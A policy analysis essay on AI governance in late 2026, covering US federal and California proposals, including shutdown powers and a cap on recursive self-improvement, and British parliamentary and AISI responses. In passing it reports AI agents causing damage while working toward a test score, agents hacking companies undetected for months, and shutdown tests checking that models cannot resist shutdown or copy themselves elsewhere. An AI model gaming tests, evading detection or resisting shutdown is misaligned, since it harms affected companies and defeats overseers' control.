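Clayton had rejected a pause before Trump appointed him. On 30 September he told CNBC that it would not be a sound strategy for the United States to back away from advanced models while other countries kept developing them. He also said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harm from AI.

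None of this rules out new laws. The force will consider possible steps by Congress as well as existing statutes, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. It could recommend compulsory incident reports or standards for testing advanced models without contradicting anything Clayton has said. A cap on automated AI research seems much less likely, because its supporters would have to persuade a group whose purpose is to keep America ahead that slower progress would help.

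Clayton told CNBC that the government had promoted aviation and safety at the same time, and that during his years at the SEC it had promoted investment and investor protection together. This is a fair reply to the view that safety and growth must always conflict, but the comparison may help the advisers more than he intended. Federal officials must certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and they can ground the whole fleet when something goes wrong. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances. The government had compulsory powers in both industries, and it has so far declined to seek comparable powers over AI.

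### The argument about China

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Journal. He argued that falling behind would increase both the risks officials have identified and those they have not, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them.

This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, because the most capable systems would eventually be Chinese, and American officials would know less about them and have less influence over their use. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* accepted much of this argument, so they asked for tools to slow everyone down together. Clayton did not address that proposal on CNBC.

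Being first also helps less if the lead is easy to steal. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, he argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, it has fuller access to them than the American government does. Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train anything more powerful. His argument includes no proof of the theft, but if he is right, a delay to improve security would protect the lead that Clayton wants to keep.

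The size of the lead also matters. In the week of the Accord, Trump told executives that America had "a very big lead" and would keep it. A country with a hypothetical nine-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be six months ahead if its rival did not speed up, but a two-week lead would be too short for that. Trump's claim therefore weakens the case against a short slowdown. Someone who shares Clayton's view could answer that nobody knows the true gap and that secret Chinese work may have narrowed it. That is possible, but it would also cast doubt on Trump's claim.

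### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

Any rule on advanced models requires officials who can test the models. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, is responsible for this testing. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The centre is in poor condition, according to the Associated Press investigation of 8 November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart and a small fraction of what a company spends to build one leading model. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform,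 and Congress began asking why in August. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are hard to check. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had altered a result.

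Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the wider move towards national security. He argues that, with Clayton and Michael in charge, the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy has some justification when a test shows how to make a weapon, but it is harder to defend for a general judgement about whether a company's controls work.

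More money would not solve every problem, because the science of testing agents is immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. This weakness matters for the risks the force has asked its advisers to study, because the agents at OpenAI did their damage while working toward a test score.

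### How the administration delayed releases in 2026

The administration refused new regulation but held back some models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land calls this a full circle, because Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the review. Anthropic had already chosen to limit its Mythos model to a small group of partners, and it added 150 organisations to the group on the day of the order.

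The administration then used two methods. The first was to make requests, which appears to be how OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6. A company may refuse a request, but it knows that the same government buys its products and can make business difficult for it. The second was export control, which the administration used on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. An online service is hard to confine to Americans, so such an order can in practice take a model off sale for everybody.

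The restrictions cost the companies money, but the reported measures did not prevent Anthropic from using its models to write code, run experiments or help train their successors while those models were off the market. OpenAI could also keep working while its rollout was delayed. A hold on release may even leave more chips for research, since a model that is not on sale needs no computing power to serve customers. If the hold lasts long enough, though, the lost income leaves a company with less to spend on research.

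Delaying a release is sensible if the worry is misuse by the public, because it allows time to repair software that the model could attack. But it does not restrict the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which is the danger that concerns other people.

### The case for a commission set up by Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to CNN that the force lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authority. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or was a public relations exercise. Congress could respond by creating another commission of its own, like the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

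Such a commission would have several advantages over the force. Congress would write its question, and could ask directly whether the country needs limits on automated AI research. The president could not dissolve the commission if he disliked its direction. Congress could also empower it to demand documents and testimony, as it did for the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, so that the commission would not have to rely on what the companies chose to show it.

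The main argument against a commission is that it could take too long. The earlier AI commission worked for two years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, write that by some estimates recursive self-improvement could arrive as soon as the summer of 2027. If those estimates are roughly right, a two-year study would come too late, and legislators who preferred to do nothing could use it as an excuse to wait. A commission with a six-month deadline and interim reports would be more useful, though it would have to hire experts very quickly.

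The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for legislation. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks this will be hard at today's level of concern.

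Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also thinks supermajorities might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring incident reports to Congress. A wavering senator could support a commission more easily than either of these measures, because a commission commits nobody to a rule.

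Supporters could also attach a commission to a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign. Congress created the 2018 AI commission this way, through the annual defence act. If that failed, the House could set up a select committee without the approval of the Senate or the president. Such a committee can issue subpoenas, but its members would be politicians with little time, and it would last only as long as the majority wanted it.

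Some members of Congress do not want to wait for more advice. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version of her FRONTIER Act that would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and set a federal minimum for AI law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a SAFE AI Act the same day, and a growing number of their colleagues are calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues see some chance of these efforts succeeding, but think the states are more likely to act quickly, especially California, where an expert group had just proposed a cap.

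## California's expert group and its proposed cap on self-improving AI

The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2026 could advise only on California law, but a law that applied only to Californian companies would still cover most frontier AI development in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) Newsom counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there. The group's report also proposes a legal power to cap one kind of AI research, which is rare in government advice.

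### From a vetoed bill to an executive order

In 2024 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, and would have clarified their liability for harm. Several of those developers fought the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and Newsom vetoed it. He called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

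He then asked a working group for alternatives. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of the bill. The group sought comments from more than 60 experts and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It backed no particular bill but concluded that the industry needed independent evaluation.

Later that year Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). CalMatters calls the law a compromise because it requires transparency without giving the state control.

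The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in that law. According to CalMatters, a company must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". State law defines such a risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so a company might never report a similar attack to the state.

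On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Newsom signed the executive order. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days, until 16 November, to consult national experts on whether certain changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. He named four:

- Large frontier developers would have to host independent verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits.
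- Independent verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file.
- Every frontier model would need a kill switch, and verifiers would keep testing that it works.
- The incidents that companies must report would include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a system.

Two of these, outside audits and the kill switch, revive parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. None of the four limits research. But Newsom asked the agency to address "at least" these four, which left room for other proposals, such as the cap on self-improving AI. He also noted in the order's preamble that some company leaders wanted the industry to pace its development.

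### The four experts and the agency

Newsom released the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. Four experts had advised on it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

- Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and the first chief digital officer of the White House.
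- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, formerly led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as its acting director.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science, was a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the testing centre now called CAISSI.

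Hadfield had also reviewed a draft of the 2025 report. The governor lists no current job at a frontier developer for any of the four, which gives them more distance from the industry than the chip and software executives on the president's science council. But a cap on automated research depends on knowing which parts of the work AI systems already do, and the people who train frontier models know this best.

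The Government Operations Agency, which answers to Governor Newsom, wrote the report after consulting the experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, though press accounts often attribute the recommendations to the experts. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president in 2028, presented the report in Washington as a contrast with Trump's reliance on AI companies to police themselves. Bold proposals were politically useful to him, which is relevant to judging them.

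The agency considered only catastrophic risk. It did not explore how to protect people from automated discrimination, job loss or harm to children. People who helped write the recommendations argue that a system of trained auditors would make those harms easier to test for later.

### What the report recommends

The main recommendations fall at different points on the scale that runs from the use of a system to the research behind it.

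| Recommendation | What it acts on | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| State standards for safety, security and transparency | Release; training and internal deployment | Ordinary regulation |
| Licensed verifiers who test models throughout development | Release; training and internal deployment | Ordinary regulation |
| Reports of critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Use; training and internal deployment | Ordinary regulation |
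| Proof that a developer can shut its model down | Use; training and internal deployment | Ordinary regulation |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Use; training and internal deployment | Power to stop |
| Disclosure of the compute used to automate AI development | Research | Ordinary regulation |
| Power to limit recursive self-improvement | Research | Cap |

The state would set the standards, taking account of national and international ones. At present each developer writes its own safety framework, so two companies can publish very different plans and both comply with the law. Verifiers could test models against common standards during training as well as before release, which would cover internal models such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

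Shortening the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours would help officials only once a company has noticed the incident, and Newsom wrote in his order that some AI agents had hacked other companies undetected for months. The agency also wants companies to report more kinds of incident, which may matter more than the deadline because it would cover escapes and break-ins that injure nobody. It would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom may know about incidents that a company has kept quiet.

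The shutdown power has the most detailed design. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in Dubai, a developer would work with its cloud providers to prepare a protocol for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to a model. Independent bodies would regularly test the protocol and check that the model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. If something went wrong, the developer would have to try to contain it first. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act.

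To issue an emergency order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

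The power is narrower than the general moratorium in the Gladstone plan, because a Californian order would apply to a particular model and a court could review it quickly. The high bar for evidence is hard to meet when a model is good at hiding its aims, because there is little compelling evidence until it acts. The agency also acknowledges that an order to the developer may not switch off a model already running on servers outside the developer's control.

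### The verifiers and the two laws behind them

Much of this depends on outsiders who can examine a model competently and report what they find. Shortly before the executive order, Newsom signed two bills that began to create a profession of such examiners in California.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess systems for safety and risk. An auditor might check that a company had filed a legally required risk assessment, while a verification organisation would test whether the assessment was true, for instance by trying to make the model help with a cyberattack.

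An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission write the rules, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety, and would have chosen the verification organisations from among qualified auditors. Newsom's order gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead. The agency must post the criteria and application procedure for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The order also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the first steps on registering auditors.

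These laws provide verifiers, and the November recommendations would require developers to give them enough access to the models to do their job. Verifiers would need a state licence and would have to give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could then see what a verifier found even if the company wanted to keep it from the public, which matters after OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to a single week.

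Auditors' reliance on laboratories for payment is a further problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The agency therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and it wants the power to revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence or lacks technical skill. Assignment would remove the incentive to please a client. But the state would then have to match scarce experts to companies, and a bad match could leave a frontier model with inspectors who do not understand it.

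The agency would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI.

The schedule is slow by the standards of the field. If the agency waits until the deadline to post its criteria, organisations cannot apply until May 2027, and they would then have to win approval and hire staff. By some estimates, recursive self-improvement could arrive as early as that summer. Legislators who believe those estimates would need an interim arrangement, such as temporary licences for groups that already test frontier models.

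### The power to cap recursive self-improvement

According to the governor's summary, the expert group recommends "power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI)", defined as a scenario in which "an AI model can design its own successor without human input". The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm and to make the dangers of unchecked AI visible.

As worded, the proposal would let officials impose a cap, but researchers would not have to change anything until an official used that power. The Gladstone report likewise left the ceiling on training compute to a future agency. Officials could adjust the limit as the technology changed, without waiting for a new statute, but a developer might spend billions on computing power for automated research and learn afterwards that it could use only part of it.

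Published accounts describe different targets for the power.

| Account | What the state could limit |
|---|---|
| Governor of California | Development and use of RSI, in which a model designs its successor without human input |
| CalMatters | The use of AI to design AI |
| Al Bayan | Automated research, if it carries catastrophic risks |

Whether the law had any effect would depend on its definition of the restricted activity. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips might use 25,000 of them to run AI agents that propose changes to the next model, write the code and test the results, with a human researcher approving each change before it goes into the model. If the state capped the restricted activity at 10 per cent of a company's chips, this company could carry on as before under the governor's definition, because work with some human input doesn't count as recursive self-improvement.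 If the cap applied to all use of AI to design AI, the company would have to take 15,000 chips off that work.

The strict reading of RSI matches its usual technical meaning, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* also uses the term only for full automation. A cap on RSI in that sense would restrict something no company is publicly known to be doing yet.

A cap on self-improving AI would be easier to pass before anyone depends on what it forbids, and a company that expected one might design its research so that people kept a real part in it. But a company could easily get around a cap on self-improvement "without human input" by hiring someone to approve changes without reviewing them. Legislators would have to define human input, perhaps by requiring that the person understand the change and have time to reject it, and a regulator would have to check that companies met this requirement.

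The broad reading would prevent that trick, but it would also slow bug fixes, safety research and everything else that programmers at these companies now do with AI. Al Bayan's version is between the two. It would let officials restrict automated research short of full RSI, but only where that research carried a catastrophic risk.

Even that version leaves the trigger unclear. All research on powerful models carries some chance of catastrophe, and the accounts give no probability at which the state could act. The shutdown power, by contrast, requires compelling evidence of an imminent threat. Applying the same test to recursive self-improvement would defeat the purpose of a cap, which is to slow the process before the threat is imminent. A weaker test would let officials act on a forecast, and AI forecasters disagree by decades.

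The governor's summary also does not specify who would set the cap, what unit it would use or how long it would last. The obvious candidates to set it are the Government Operations Agency, which will write the rules for verifiers, and the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53. Neither is a research body, so either would rely on the verifiers for technical judgement.

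Disclosure could work sooner than the rest of the proposal. Developers would have to tell the state how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They could report this without settling where automation ends and recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins, and two years of figures would show how quickly AI systems were taking over the work. Companies might classify the same experiment differently, so they would need common reporting rules. Officials would still have to solve the technical problem of measuring compute and verifying a cap, but they could hardly enforce one without such figures.

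Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wants to go much further than a cap. "We need to stop, ban self-improving AI," he said in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). A ban doesn't need a numerical limit, but it needs a definition of self-improving AI even more than a cap does, because a company whose work met the definition would have to stop that work completely.

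### Objections to a state cap

The Trump administration, by contrast, opposes new AI regulation. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that differing state rules would make the country less competitive. The Senate removed the ban from that year's budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

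California's earlier experts answered the charge of fragmentation in their 2025 report. In a passage that Government Technology reprints, they wrote that good state policy could protect consumers and still leave a path for federal action. This argument is persuasive for incident reports, since a company can send much the same report to several states, but it is weaker for a cap. One state's officials would set the pace of research for companies that matter to the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. Newsom replies that Congress can take over whenever it likes. He asked Congress and Trump to adopt the framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

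When Californian members of Congress demanded emergency legislation in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race to China if lawmakers smothered innovation. His argument applies more strongly to a state than to the federal government, because California cannot negotiate a matching slowdown with Beijing. If it capped its own companies while nobody else acted, it would produce the one-sided slowdown that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to avoid. The state could answer that it can hold the power to impose a cap without using it immediately. Officials could collect the figures now and impose a cap only when other governments were ready or the danger of waiting exceeded the danger of falling behind.

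A developer could also leave California to avoid the cap. Moving a headquarters is expensive, and researchers may refuse to follow because so many other employers are nearby. But if the cap is badly drafted, a company could keep its headquarters in California and run the automated research in a data centre in Texas, under a manager who lives there. New York and Illinois have transparency laws similar to SB 53, so leaving California would not free a company from that kind of duty, but those laws would not stop it from moving a research team to a state without a cap.

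California could try to stop this by barring a company from selling its models in the state unless it obeyed the cap everywhere. The company would then probably argue in court that California was regulating business beyond its borders, which the Constitution restricts by giving Congress power over commerce between states. In a related case in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But that ban covered meat sold in California. A cap on research might cover experiments that never lead to a product on sale there, and a court could see that as regulating much further outside the state.

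Other constitutional challenges would depend on the drafting. A company might argue that computer code is speech, a claim that would be strongest against a ban on publishing research and weaker against a limit on how many chips may run automated experiments. It might also argue that a penalty for unlawful "self-improvement" is too vague for anyone to know how to obey, which is a good reason to define the cap in compute or another quantity that companies can count. The main objection to a shutdown order would be that the state acts before a hearing. The usual remedy is prompt court review, which the agency has included.

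### Who would turn the advice into law

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January. CalMatters reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". The quoted pledge does not include the cap on recursive self-improvement. Becerra supported money for CalCompute during his campaign.

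Anthropic's response has a similar emphasis. Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the 2025 working group. He now speaks for a company that the proposed rules would bind, though its chief executive has himself called for legal speed limits on full recursive self-improvement.

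Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. They passed SB 1047 over fierce industry opposition two years ago, so a majority could plausibly support audits and shutdown powers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will not be there to lead the effort because voters have elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the report to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A win for Bonta would make such attacks more expensive for developers, but a state legislator would still have to sponsor a bill creating a power to limit automated research.

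## The United Kingdom: a Commons committee, the AI Security Institute and a cabinet committee

On 18 November 2026, the day Newsom released California's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons proposed a regulator with the power to pause the training of an AI model. A British law would have a national government behind it, unlike a Californian one, but it would directly cover much less of the industry. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

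### The Commons inquiry

The committee has eleven members, seven from the governing Labour Party and two each from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs it. It scrutinises the department responsible for business, innovation, science and trade, and took up frontier AI as part of that work.

The inquiry opened on 13 October with three panels, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond to that evidence straight away. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, appeared last, together with senior officials. Byrne complained afterwards that the officials had admitted the government still hadn't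 decided how or when to act.

The companies' own evidence to MPs was damaging, even though their representatives had a business to defend. The companies said they would not release an unsafe model, yet each applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former staff also described commercial pressures, contracts and financial penalties that discourage people from speaking up, though people who resign over safety are bound to be more worried than the colleagues who stay.

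The members agreed their report on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing. They are keeping the inquiry open so they can publish more reports and return to questions that ministers have not answered.

### Ten gaps in British law

The committee found ten gaps in the country's safeguards. They fall roughly as follows on the scale from the use of a system to the research behind it.

| Gap | What a remedy would act on |
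|---|---|
| I. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Every stage |
| II. No legal right for officials to examine models | Release; training and internal deployment |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | Release; training and internal deployment |
| IV. Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment | Training and internal deployment |
| V. No compulsory safety evidence before release | Release |
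| VI. No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Use; training and internal deployment |
| VII. No power to stop | Use; release; possibly training |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release | Release |
| IX. Unclear liability and redress | Use |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Every stage |

None of the gaps is about research itself, and the committee did not propose a cap on automated AI research like California's. Gaps IV and VII come closest, because a company barred from training or using a model internally cannot use it to build the next one.

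The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to close these gaps. Its members think one law will not be enough, so they also propose a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### Pausing training and stopping deployment

Under gap IV, new safeguards would apply while a company is still developing a system. The committee has in mind safeguards for training, internal use before release, and containment, which means keeping a model inside an environment it cannot leave. A new regulator could pause high-risk training and testing. Developers of systems that the law designates as high-risk would have to back up their safety claims and give outside evaluators meaningful access. They would also need a new assessment if a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed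 materially.

Suppose a London laboratory has a model assessed in January and keeps training it, and by June the model breaks into twice as many practice networks. That would probably count as a material change, so evaluators would examine the model again. If the laboratory could not show that its sandbox would hold the stronger model, the regulator could order it to stop the training or the tests until the sandbox was adequate.

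Gap VII covers disagreements between a developer and the public authorities. AISI can now tell a company that a model looks dangerous, but the company can release it anyway. The regulator would be able to delay or prohibit deployment and suspend a service already in operation if its risks could not be controlled.

In their summary, the members describe gap VII as a lack of powers to "restrict or halt deployment", while the Society for Computers & Law says it also covers unsafe development. If a bill followed the narrower description, the pause on training would depend entirely on gap IV.

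Ministers on the committee, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. Developers would be entitled to know who set a limit and on what evidence, and to challenge it. Whoever drafts the bill would have to decide whether a pause stays in force during a challenge, as it would in California until a court suspended it. A developer wrongly paused for six months could lose its place among the leading companies, but if the pause were lifted during the challenge, a dangerous training run could finish before the appeal was heard.

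The British trigger also looks easier to meet than the Californian one. California's officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent threat, whereas the Commons committee would let the regulator act where risks cannot be controlled. That could be established before anything goes wrong, for example by showing that a sandbox leaks. But "high-risk" could cover almost every frontier model unless ministers define it carefully, which they have not done (gap I).

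A power to pause testing needs particular care, because tests are also how people find out that a model is dangerous. A sensible regulator would stop a hacking test in a poor sandbox but let the developer repeat it in a better one.

The committee's proposed rules on testing and internal models would have covered the work behind the attack on Hugging Face if it had been done in Britain. But OpenAI did not notice the attack itself, so a regulator would not have known to intervene. Rules on containment would have offered more protection than the power to stop work, because they apply before a test begins.

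### Why the committee wants a separate regulator

Some people would give these powers to AISI itself. A campaigner for an international ban on developing superintelligence wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that AISI is well placed to become the regulator because it already has the expertise. The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should instead be an independent technical body without regulatory duties.

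I think the committee was right to separate testing from enforcement, because a company will discuss a model's faults more openly with scientists who can't fine it. But AISI currently depends on goodwill, which is a serious weakness. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but neither statement contradicts the report. A legal right of access would solve the problem without turning the scientists into enforcers, though the regulator would then have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few experts.

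The government's reply is due by 18 January 2027, under the usual two-month convention. The government has been slow on this subject before. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer was still asking when the government would begin its consultation and whether it would consider regulating AI at the point of development as well as at the point of use.

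### The human rights committee's proposal

Another parliamentary committee had already asked for a law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The report concentrates on harms that AI already causes. The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

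The human rights committee recommends a dedicated AI bill and a single, independent regulator for AI. Many regulators each deal with some of the harms, and nobody coordinates them. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the new regulator would write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. Riskier systems would face stricter duties. After a public consultation on the details, the law would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation and inappropriate profiling.

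Almost all of this is ordinary regulation. The bans apply to uses of AI, so a company could keep making its models more capable. But the committee also wants everyone in the supply chain, starting with the system's designers, to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. Its members object that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses know less about the models and have less money to prevent harm. Requiring these checks at the design stage could slow developers down, though the purpose is to make them responsible.

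The two committees would need to reconcile their regulators. A body that judges whether a recruitment tool discriminates needs very different staff from one that decides whether to halt a training run. One organisation could do both, but there would be far more discrimination cases, and they might take up most of its attention.

The government also had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the human rights committee. Ministers do not appear to have published a reply by early December.

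Some parliamentarians would go much further than either committee. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban on developing and operating superintelligence. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is before Parliament, but Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest in a series of private members' bills, which rarely become law without government support.

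### The AI Security Institute's letter

AISI had until then mostly left policy to others. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". Its first survey of frontier AI, published that December, was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

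On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) argues from what companies do now to what may happen if they continue. It draws on three years of AISI's research, data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and work by independent evaluators.

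**AI is already speeding up AI research.** OpenAI told AISI that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that AI now plays a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, but the company has not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

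Agents can work for a long time and produce little of value, so these figures don't measure how much faster the models are improving. The directors relied for that on METR, which had investigated Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Progress that took a year at the old rate would take about nine months at the bottom of that range and four at the top.

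Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Capabilities must advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from automation. Before METR's report appeared, the company told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and read only the redacted report.

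**The process could lead to recursive self-improvement.** In the passages Burnham read to MPs, de Zoete and Burnikell call it "highly uncertain" how far the automation will go and whether it could ever run entirely without people. If it did, changes that once took years could happen much faster. They think a considerable acceleration is possible in 2027.

Press reports made the letter sound more confident than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister makes that remark himself, between two quotations from the letter.

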